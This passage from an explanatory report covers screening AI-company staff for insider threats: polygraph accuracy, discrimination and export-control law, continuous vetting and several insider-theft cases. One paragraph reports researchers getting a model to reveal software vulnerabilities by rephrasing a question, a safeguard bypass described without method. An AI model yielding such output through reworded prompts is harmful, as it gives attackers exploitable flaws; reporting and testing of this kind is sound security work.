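At the sensitive threshold, the test catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of innocent people. Because there are 999 innocent people for every spy, it fails about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches. The strict threshold avoids most of these false positives but misses eight of the ten spies.

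Using the Association's accuracy figure of 85% would change the result little. If the test were that accurate for both honest and dishonest people, it would still fail about 1,500 of the honest ones.

Testing only the people closest to the weights would be of limited help, because Larkfield could not tell from the results whether one of them was a spy. Suppose it could lawfully test 200 of them, and one was a spy. At the sensitive threshold, about 32 innocent people would fail, and the spy would have a one in five chance of passing. If there were no spy, about 32 people would still fail.

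The test is more informative when other evidence has narrowed the list of suspects. If there is a one in four chance that a suspect stole the weights, failing at the same threshold raises that chance to about five in eight, and passing lowers it to about one in fourteen. A failed test is still weak grounds for accusing someone of theft, but it could help investigators decide whom to look at next. The calculation gives some support to EPPA's distinction between screening everyone and investigating a suspect.

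### Why government agencies still use polygraphs

Intelligence agencies also argue that people often admit things during a polygraph interview that they left off their forms, and that the prospect of a test deters spies from applying. Both effects are plausible even if the machine detects nothing, as long as people believe that it works.

The National Research Council accepted that polygraph tests can produce admissions, though some have little to do with the purpose of the question. It found no direct scientific evidence on how well the tests deter spies. Agencies would also need to know how many of these admissions a skilled interviewer could get without the machine. Relying on admissions does little to catch a trained spy who keeps his nerve. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying.

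The government kept using polygraphs anyway. Aftergood (2014), in *DNI Issues Directive on Polygraph Policy*, describes a directive on using them to vet federal staff for clearances and sensitive positions, and concludes that the practice is "here to stay". Agencies also use polygraphs to look for leakers. Axios' *Trump's paranoid security state* (2025) reports that the FBI tested senior agents to find the sources of fairly harmless news stories, and the Pentagon used polygraphs to hunt for a leaker in 2026. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, calls such tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* and is wary of how certain their results can seem.

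### Who has proposed polygraphs for AI staff

Michael Evanoff, a former assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the security firm Verkada, recommends that private companies doing work related to national security give job applicants polygraphs "if necessary," according to Huxiu. He also recommends checking applicants' finances, social contacts and social media, and repeating the financial checks after hiring.

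A private AI developer cannot lawfully follow this advice on polygraphs when hiring. EPPA has no exemption for companies whose work merely affects national security, and its investigation exemption covers only current employees. The SL5 standard's top tiers rely on interviews with employees and their referees, which a private company can lawfully conduct. The checks in Anthropic's privacy policy do not include a lie-detector test.

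## Can an AI company screen by nationality?

An American AI company generally cannot refuse to hire people because of the country they come from, and it cannot turn away most green-card holders for not being citizens. But export law can require the company to keep some foreign employees away from particular technology until the government grants a licence. To comply with both sets of rules, the company has to decide separately whom it hires and what each person may see.

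### Citizenship and immigration status

The U.S. Code's *§ 1324b* (2020) bars employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. It protects citizens, nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents (green card holders). Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which takes most people five years. That is why the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision* refers only to "recent" permanent residents.

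Researchers on temporary work visas belong to none of these groups. Section 1324b therefore does not stop Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, from rejecting an applicant because he would need a visa. The applicant might have a claim under section 1981, an older civil rights law. In *Sagana v. Tenorio* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers California held that section 1981 prohibits discrimination against people for not being citizens.

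An employer may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A defence contractor can therefore insist on a citizen for a job that needs a security clearance. Larkfield cannot reserve its weight-custodian jobs for citizens just because it thinks they are safer, since only its own security policy would require it. It may choose a citizen over a non-citizen if the two are equally qualified, but such ties are probably rare among specialised researchers.

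Section 1324b covers hiring, firing and paid recruitment, but not the assignment of work. Larkfield therefore has more freedom under it to limit what a new employee can access than to reject an applicant. The statute's fines are small, from $250 to $2,000 per person for a first violation, before adjustments for inflation. A judge can also order the employer to hire the rejected applicant and give her back pay, which could cost far more if she is an AI researcher.

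### National origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating against anyone, including visa holders, based on national origin. Under its main provision, *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, an employer may not refuse to hire someone, dismiss them or give them worse conditions because of where they or their family come from. An employer breaks the law even if national origin was only one of its motives.

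The law distinguishes citizenship from national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not forbid discrimination by citizenship unless its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. An AI company that refused to hire anyone on a visa would exclude Canadians and Chinese alike, and could argue that national origin had nothing to do with it. A company that refused only Chinese visa holders would probably be discriminating by national origin, even though its rule would be much narrower and fit the security concern better.

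A rule that never mentions nationality can also break Title VII. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the law's "adverse impact" test to national origin. Suppose Larkfield asks every applicant about relatives in China, and Chinese-born applicants fail the check more often. Larkfield would have to show that the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It could still lose if the applicant identified a less discriminatory alternative that Larkfield refused to adopt. The question would be much easier to defend for a custodian of model weights than for a recruiter. Larkfield could not use business necessity as a defence if it intended to exclude Chinese-born people.

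Title VII also has a national-security exception. An employer may reject or dismiss someone who has not met a security requirement for the job or for access to the premises, but only if the requirement is part of a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. A company can rely on this exception when the government refuses an engineer a clearance that her job requires. A company's own vetting policy does not qualify, however strict the policy or real the threat. Congress or the president would first have to set up a programme that covered the job.

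### The General Motors settlement

Employers sometimes break anti-discrimination law because they misunderstand export law. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department determined that it had discriminated against non-citizens. The company had made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work, as part of its check on who could see export-controlled technology. The passport was irrelevant, because export law treats permanent residents as "U.S. persons", who need no government permission to see such technology. For almost two years, General Motors had also combined this check with the one that every American employer makes on a new employee's right to work. Employees may choose which valid documents to show for the right-to-work check.

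Under the settlement, the company had to separate the two checks, drop the passport rule, train its staff and accept monitoring by the department. In another case, Honda Aircraft wrongly limited jobs to citizens and permanent residents, excluding refugees and people with asylum, who are also U.S. persons. It paid $44,626, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls*.

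The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) points out that the main export regulations contain no hiring requirements. It advises employers to ask for proof of status only if the job involves controlled technology, to explain why they are asking, and to store the documents separately from the right-to-work forms.

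The Justice Department has since shifted its emphasis to protecting US workers. In April 2026, a company that had discouraged American workers from applying for jobs agreed to pay $255,420, in the department's ninth settlement since it relaunched an initiative in 2025 to protect them. The department still looks at employers' export-control checks on workers. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* include a March 2026 letter to a Miami manufacturer that had described "U.S. persons" incompletely.

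### When showing someone technology counts as an export

Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is exporting it, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS treats the release as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so an Indian engineer who has since become British counts as British. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country.

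In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified this rule on the grounds that working side by side in a laboratory is the most effective way to disclose sensitive know-how. Under the same guidance, a person's employer can matter as well as their nationality. BIS treated a visitor on sabbatical from an Indian organisation on its Entity List, a list of restricted foreign organisations, as if he were the organisation itself. But a company could hire someone who had left such an organisation, subject to the usual licence rules.

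The State Department controls military technology under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its researchers, explains that releasing such technology to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship, or is a permanent resident. The Commerce Department therefore treats a Canadian who grew up as a Chinese citizen as Canadian, but the State Department also treats them as Chinese, and its policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

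These categories fit AI models badly. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the form that a computer runs, and it is unclear whether model weights count as source code, object code or technology. The January 2025 export rule controlled weights directly, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Developers also face a less obvious risk, because a model's answer can itself be controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The test may release controlled information to that employee, even if the model itself is not controlled.

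Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have long handled deemed exports with a technology control plan, which sets out who may access controlled technology and how those limits are enforced. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An aerospace firm can log who opens which drawing, but an AI company also needs to log employees' prompts and its models' outputs, because the controlled information may not exist until someone prompts a model for it.

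### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models and, for a time, to foreign nationals who worked there. The controls stemmed from a security test, not a suspected spy. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises media reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found they could get Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took this finding to the White House.

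On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

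Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for all of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company confirmed that the order also covered its own foreign employees, who lost access too. It argued that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could also find them. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that weekend calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. According to the government, Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

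Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, expressly including those on deemed exports. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks and to cooperate with the government. By 1 July, Fable 5 was available worldwide again, according to Fortune (2026).

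The order was a poor match for the danger that prompted it. An American criminal could have got the same answers with the same trick, while a Canadian employee of Anthropic who had never tried it lost access. Commerce's best defence is that it had to act quickly with the powers it had, and that export law works by controlling what reaches foreigners.

Those powers may not have covered the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as the first to treat a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. BIS had also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is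 transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. In a letter on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Liccardo's office questioned what the order meant for the rest of the industry.

If sending a query to a model can be an export, which is disputed, a developer might need a licence for every foreign employee who uses a controlled model, including those with no access to its weights. The withdrawal settled this question only for Anthropic's two models. In November 2026 the administration went on to restrict remote foreign use of advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

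### The case for barring some nationals

Before the June order, administration officials considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models altogether, according to a report by The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

A serious argument supports a narrower bar, on citizens of a few hostile states. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and an employee whose parents live there may have little choice but to comply if an official visits them. She may be honest when the company hires her, and a private employer can do little to check her contacts abroad. A fixed rule is also cheap to apply, spares employees an investigation of their families, and leaves the company no room to make exceptions.

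Nationality is a rough measure of who is open to pressure. A bar based on export law's definition of a foreign person would stop applying to a Chinese citizen once she got a green card, although her parents would be no safer. It would also miss Americans who sell secrets for money, as Aldrich Ames did. Just Security notes that Beijing has tried to recruit leading researchers with no ties to China. The company would also lose many people who pose no threat, because the field relies heavily on researchers from abroad.

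Larkfield could not lawfully adopt such a bar on its own initiative. The government could make it lawful, because section 1324b and Title VII both have exceptions for certain government requirements.

### Judging people by their contacts and access

A company could instead screen people by their ties and how much damage they could do. Military export rules already contain a version of this test. The eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions* lets an approved foreign company, such as a British manufacturer that receives American military parts, share them with employees of other nationalities without asking the State Department about each person. The company can rely on security clearances from its own government. Otherwise it must screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a confidentiality agreement.

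Those contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home or salary there, business relationships, continued allegiance, and recent or continuing contact with its agents or nationals. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that the department adopted the rule partly because its earlier demands for employees' nationalities and birthplaces conflicted with other countries' human rights, privacy and labour laws.

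An American AI developer cannot use section 126.18 for its own foreign staff, but it can copy the test. The test separates contacts from nationality less cleanly than it appears to. Read literally, "contact with nationals" could cover a weekly call to one's mother. Under the rule, an employee with substantive contacts in China or several other countries is presumed to be a diversion risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Many Chinese citizens would fail a strict version of the test because they keep in touch with their families.

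Just Security proposes to reduce this problem by making the depth of the check depend on access:

- Most employees would go through only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people and organisations.
- Employees who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber abilities, would also have a review of their substantive contacts.
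- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would judge them on factors adapted from the government's clearance guidelines, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

This is less demanding than the SL5 standard, under which even a recruiter would complete a Private SF-86. A company could still keep particular people away from particular tasks. Just Security suggests that the State Department's policy of denial is a reason to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, but not from models in general.

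The article offers no evidence that reviewing contacts catches spies, and a careless reviewer could punish researchers for their honesty, since the honest ones are the most likely to disclose awkward ties. The proposal also focuses on foreign employees, but Larkfield would do better to give everyone in the same job the same review, including citizens. An American with a business in Shenzhen may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California, and a uniform rule would be easier to defend under Title VII.

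Even so, a company acting alone has good reason to choose this approach. It is mostly lawful now, it covers people whom a nationality bar would miss, and access limits can reduce the harm from its mistakes.

### Three researchers apply for one job

Suppose Larkfield needs someone to test how well an unreleased model can help with biological weapons. The job does not involve handling the model's weights. Three strong candidates apply. The first was born in China and has had a green card for two years. The second is her sister, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Their parents live in Shanghai. The third candidate is a Canadian on a work visa.

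| | Permanent resident born in China | Canadian on a visa | Chinese citizen on a visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected by section 1324b from rejection over citizenship status | Yes | No | No |
| Protected by Title VII from rejection over national origin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commerce licence for controlled technology | Not needed | Only if exports of it to Canada need one | Only if exports of it to China need one |
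| Access to ITAR technical data | No permission needed | May need State Department permission | State Department policy is to refuse |

Larkfield cannot reject the permanent resident for lacking citizenship or for being Chinese. Since the job may involve controlled information, it can ask her to prove that she is a U.S. person, and her green card is enough proof. It should not demand a Chinese passport, as General Motors might have done. It can review her contacts if it does the same for the other candidates, and that review would cover her parents. Under the Just Security scheme, Larkfield would ask how much she could take if someone threatened her parents, and might decide that logging her queries would be enough of a precaution.

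For the Canadian, the main question is what information he might get from the model. Exceptions for partner countries cover some of the technology that the Commerce Department controls, so he may not need a licence for it. The ITAR rules on military data are harder to satisfy. If he used to be a Chinese citizen, ITAR would treat a release to him as an export to China as well, and Larkfield would have to exclude him from the same tests as the Chinese applicant.

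Export law treats the Chinese citizen very differently from her sister, although they have the same parents. Larkfield may hire her, because the export rules do not regulate hiring. But it needs a licence to show her controlled technology, and must keep her away from that work while it applies for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each person. Larkfield would submit her passport, visa and work permit, its technology control plan, and a CV covering her education, research, military service and any gaps. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people and the company accepts the licence conditions.

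The application must also identify the technology by its classification number. That is simple for a machine tool, but Larkfield cannot list in advance everything a model might output about biological weapons. If some of that output turned out to be military data, a Commerce licence would not cover it. Larkfield would probably have to offer her a different job, such as testing the model for honesty, and assign the weapons tests to someone else. If those tests were the whole job, it could argue that it had rejected her because she could not lawfully do the work, not because she was Chinese. That argument would be much weaker if it had never checked whether she needed a licence or could get one.

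If BIS granted a licence for some of the work, Larkfield would have to report each year on her visa and employment, and the licence would lapse if her visa did. Even with her parents still in Shanghai, she would no longer need the licence once she got a green card.

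## Is a check at hiring enough, or must screening continue?

A check at hiring is not enough, because most known insider threats developed after the person was hired. But repeating the same check helps less than one might expect, because in the best-documented cases at AI companies the warning signs were in access logs, travel and outside business dealings, not in criminal or credit records.

### Linwei Ding at Google

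Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

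Nothing in the timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) suggests that a check when Google hired Ding in 2019 would have found a problem. Ding started work on 13 May 2019 and began copying files on 21 May 2022. Less than a month later, the head of a Beijing start-up emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer, for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding then spent five months in China, where he helped the start-up look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either company.

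In the first year he took more than 1,000 files. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google logged file transfers but did not discover these uploads until 19 months after the first one.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing and resigned. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. According to the indictment, Google searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning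 Ding's badge at his American office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

Regular rescreening might not have caught him sooner. The intervals in the SL5 standard run from 18 months for the lowest tier of staff to 13 for the highest. If Google had rescreened him every 18 months from his first day, one check would have fallen on 13 May 2022, eight days before the first upload, and the next in November 2023, when he had already taken most of the files. On a 13-month cycle, one check would have fallen in August 2022, during the thefts, but a search of court and credit records would probably have found nothing. The next check, in September 2023, could have found the Shanghai company if someone had searched Chinese business registers.

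Asking Ding about loyalty to a foreign government might not have revealed the risk either. In a ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that nothing at the trial had linked Ding's Chinese colleagues to China's government. The evidence suggested only that, in late 2023, Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government". An employer would learn more about an insider like this by asking about outside business interests.

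### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him in October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. As of October, they had also not explained why he might have wanted the recordings, according to Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

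He would have looked like a strong applicant. His lawyers told the court that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and been a permanent resident since 2020. Prosecutors referred to his decade of well-paid technology jobs in the Bay Area. He would have passed almost any commercial background check, and OpenAI could not lawfully have rejected him for being Saudi.

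A deeper check might have found one thing, his contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who prosecutors say was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. They allege that the two exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a blog post based on WIRED's reporting, so the contact may have begun before OpenAI hired him. A form that asked about foreign contacts could have revealed it if he had answered fully. But it is legal to discuss a job with a foreign employer, and many AI engineers get such offers. In the messages, he allegedly said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. A reviewer in mid-2025 might have seen a possible conflict of interest but would have had little reason to suspect a plan to bug a meeting room.

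More specific signs came later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), prosecutors allege that before the recorder appeared he used a workplace software tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. AsiaOne, citing a court filing, reports that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet its ministers. An engineer could have an innocent reason for any one of these searches. They look odd as a group, but only someone who already had a reason to compare them would notice.

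OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days after the company thinks someone installed it. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. Prosecutors say that he went in on 5 October and looked behind the television, and that security staff found a similar device that day in a bag with his wallet.

The two sides also disagree about his travel. Prosecutors pointed to one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia and to a Saudi military official who booked a flight for the defendant's wife and son after the arrest. His lawyers replied that he had bought the original tickets for his paternity leave, more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, and that the official is his wife's brother-in-law. An employer that collected information about travel plans and foreign relatives would often face the same problem, because such facts can fit either a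 planned escape or a family visit.

### An engineer leaving xAI, and applicants who were not who they claimed to be

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok model. The company alleged that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files shortly before he resigned. It said it found the copying in its security logs a few weeks later.

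No check at hiring could have predicted a rival's job offer. A later check on Li's finances would have found that he had become rich, but financial checks mostly look for debt. If xAI's account is right, the useful warning sign was that he was about to leave. An employer may not hear of a job offer until the employee resigns, so it needs logs that go back far enough to show what the employee copied before resigning.

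Applicants with false identities, like those in the Anthropic filing that Constantin quotes, are different because the danger exists before the employer makes an offer. In July 2024, for example, KnowBe4, an American company that trains office workers in computer security, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean posing as an American software engineer. He had used an American's stolen identity and an AI-altered photograph, and he passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4's security software detected him when he began loading malware onto the laptop the company had sent him.

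KnowBe4's background check failed because the records were genuine but belonged to someone else. Repeating it every year would have produced the same clean result. The company needed a better way to verify that the man on screen was the person in the records, such as an in-person identity check.

| Case | Knowable at hiring | When the risk arose | What exposed it | Would repeated record searches have helped? |
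|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Nothing evident | About three years after he joined | An investor pitch, then old logs | Only a search of Chinese business registers, and late |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Possibly his contact with a Saudi royal | Unclear; the contact may predate his hiring | Staff found the device | Probably not |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Nothing evident | When he prepared to join a rival | Security logs | No |
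| North Korean worker, KnowBe4 | His real identity, with a better identity check | Before he applied | Security software on his laptop | No |

### The longer record of American spies

Four cases are too few to support a general rule, but the US Defense Department's personnel security researchers have collected many more. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) covers 209 people. Most of them seem to have decided to spy after they got access to secrets, and few took a job in order to steal them. In a 2008 report, Herbig found that two-thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered rather than been recruited by a foreign agency. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he offered secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985.

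In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) published a study of more than 120 insider cases, many of which did not involve espionage. About 6% of the insiders had joined intending to abuse their access, outsiders recruited 15% after they had joined, and 76% acted on their own initiative.

These studies cover only people who were caught, so they probably undercount trained infiltrators. Ana Montes, for example, had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied there for 16 years before she was caught.

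Studies of insiders are also biased in the other direction. They undercount the successes of hiring checks, because a would-be spy who is turned away usually never becomes a known case. Glenn Shriver is an exception. Chinese intelligence officers paid him about $70,000 while he applied for American government jobs, and he went to prison after lying about the officers in his CIA application.

Data on companies are probably worse than data on governments. Lyons told the Senate that the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, though he believes there are thousands of incidents. Many companies don't report thefts because doing so may lose them business in China and alarm their investors. Google might also not have caught a thief who gave the same files to a friend, but Ding was unusually careless and presented himself at a conference as the head of a competing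 firm.

The evidence shows that many insiders turn after hiring, but it does not give AI companies a reliable ratio of insiders recruited after hiring to infiltrators. The share of known insiders who were infiltrators, only 6%, is the least trustworthy number in the data and therefore a poor reason to relax hiring checks.

### How the government's continuous vetting works

The US government ended periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. These traditionally took place every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret. If a problem was equally likely to arise at any point in the cycle, an average of two and a half years would pass before the next Top Secret investigation, or five years before the next Secret one. Continuous vetting can cut this delay to the time it takes for a record to reach a database and for someone to assess it. The gain is smaller when employees or their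 supervisors would have reported the problem anyway.

Security Executive Agent Directive 6 (SEAD 6), issued in 2018, set the rules for ongoing automated checks on people with security clearances. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a wider reform of federal vetting, then replaced periodic reinvestigation with them. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people.

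The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require screening to continue after someone is cleared. Once the government clears the satellite engineer from the earlier section on defence contractors, for example, an agency must enrol her with an authorised investigative service, which keeps checking her for as long as she does government work. If she works for two agencies, only one enrols her, so that they do not pay for the same checks twice.

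Under SEAD 6, the service compares her details with records covering criminal activity, terrorism, credit, foreign travel, suspicious financial transactions and her current eligibility for a clearance, as well as with public records. If police in another state arrest her for drunk driving, the arrest produces an alert, and someone first has to confirm that it concerns her and not another woman with the same name.

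Her agency must then decide whether to investigate the alert further, for example through an interview. It can also act on information from inside the government, including anything she has reported about herself. An official weighs the result under the same guidelines used for her first clearance. She might keep her clearance after a single arrest that she reported promptly, but could lose it over a third that she had hidden. If an alert points to an imminent and serious threat, the agency must deal with it immediately.

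The agency must tell any other agency she works for about the alert. If she moves to a more sensitive post elsewhere, the new agency must resolve any open alerts. The checks must end when she stops working for the government.

This system is limited by its sources and by the people who read its alerts. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general later found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, and that some supervisors had failed to report it properly. Credit and court records would not have shown this behavior. His colleagues had the best evidence, and a faster database would not have made them report it.

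### What a private company can copy

An AI company can buy some of the same information, but not the parts that are most useful against spies.

| Source | Government, for clearance holders | Private AI employer |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Police and FBI records, including new arrests | Court records from a background firm, with notice and consent; no FBI alerts without a law that authorises them |
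| Credit | Repeated credit checks | With notice and consent; in California, only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Suspicious transactions | Reports that banks file with the Treasury | None; banks may not disclose these reports |
| Foreign travel | Government travel records | What staff report, and where they log in from |
| Terrorism and foreign intelligence | Government watch lists and intelligence files | Public sanctions lists |
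| Business interests | Public records | Public records, including foreign company registers |

On the other hand, a company can see what employees do with its files. Records of that activity were the decisive evidence against Ding and are the basis of xAI's claims against Li. Google had much of what it needed to stop Ding. It logged uploads, limited network access for staff travelling to China and told employees to report remote work abroad. Its software could also raise an alarm if someone's badge was used in one country while their account logged in from another. The indictment does not state whether that alarm went off while a colleague was scanning Ding's badge.

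Google did not follow up the December alert thoroughly enough. On 8 December its investigator knew that an employee had sent company files from China to a personal account. Searching the earlier logs that day would have exposed the other thousand files and allowed Google to cut off his access three weeks sooner. Most of the damage was already done, but the same search after a first alert in June 2022 would have prevented nearly all of it.

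An AI company would therefore do better to recheck people after specific events than to rely mainly on a fixed schedule. The SL5 standard already requires a recheck after a monitoring warning or a move to a higher tier, and one would also make sense after a long stay abroad or a resignation. Each recheck should include a review of the person's past access logs as well as another criminal-record search. Scheduled rescreening is still worthwhile for the few people with the closest access to the model weights, because it lets the company ask regularly about outside work and foreign contacts.

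Rules that require employees to report travel, second jobs and foreign approaches take little effort to follow. They help honest employees most, by giving them a routine way to mention a strange offer. A dishonest employee will keep quiet, as Ding did, even though his employment agreement barred him from competing work. But if the company later discovers a second job, it can remove the employee's access for concealing it, without having to prove theft.

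### False alarms

False alarms are a problem for any screening test when offenders are rare, as the polygraph figures showed. Monitoring makes this worse because it repeats the test every day. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional AI developer, has 3,000 employees and software that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them on a given day. That produces three false alerts a day, or about 750 in a working year. If one employee is stealing files, the alert about him will be mixed in with the false ones, and a tired investigator may accept the first plausible innocent explanation.

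Larkfield can flag fewer people by looking for combinations of behaviors. Plenty of engineers travel to China, and some send a file to the wrong account, but few do both in the same week while running a start-up they haven't disclosed. But to find those few, the company has to combine travel, personnel and network data about everyone. That creates a detailed picture of the lives of its employees, most of whom will never do anything wrong.

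The law generally lets a company monitor its own systems if it gives proper notice, but lawful monitoring may still be excessive. Logs of who opened a protected file are clearly relevant to protecting it. Daily checks of every employee's credit and social media are harder to justify, because they have no such clear relevance and nothing in the four cases suggests that they would have exposed the insider any sooner. Larkfield could reasonably keep the logs for all staff and reserve questions about money, relatives and travel for people who could do serious damage.

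### Watching fewer people

It is usually better to first reduce the number of staff with access to sensitive files. Ding's job was to write software for graphics chips, yet he also took detailed designs of a different kind of chip that Google makes itself. Google had already restricted those files to staff whose duties related to them, so evidently either it had given access to too many people or his work did require some of the files. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have blocked the route he used without anyone having to judge his character.

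The same is true of the OpenAI case. A reliable lock would have kept anyone without authority out of the conference room, whatever their motives. An internal AI tool limited to the information each user was permitted to see might not have shown a product engineer which executives were going to Saudi Arabia.

Smaller groups are also easier to monitor well. If only 50 people at Larkfield can reach the weights, the same software would raise about a dozen false alerts a year instead of 750. An investigator could follow up every alert by reading the logs and talking to the person's manager. Keeping the group that small is realistic for model weights, but much harder for a new training method that 300 researchers use every day.

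## What does strict screening cost in talent, speed and dissent?

Strict screening can drive away researchers with foreign ties, slow down research, and give managers a way to punish critics. The loss of talent and the delays depend mostly on how many people a company screens closely, while the danger to critics depends more on who decides the cases and on what grounds.

### Talent

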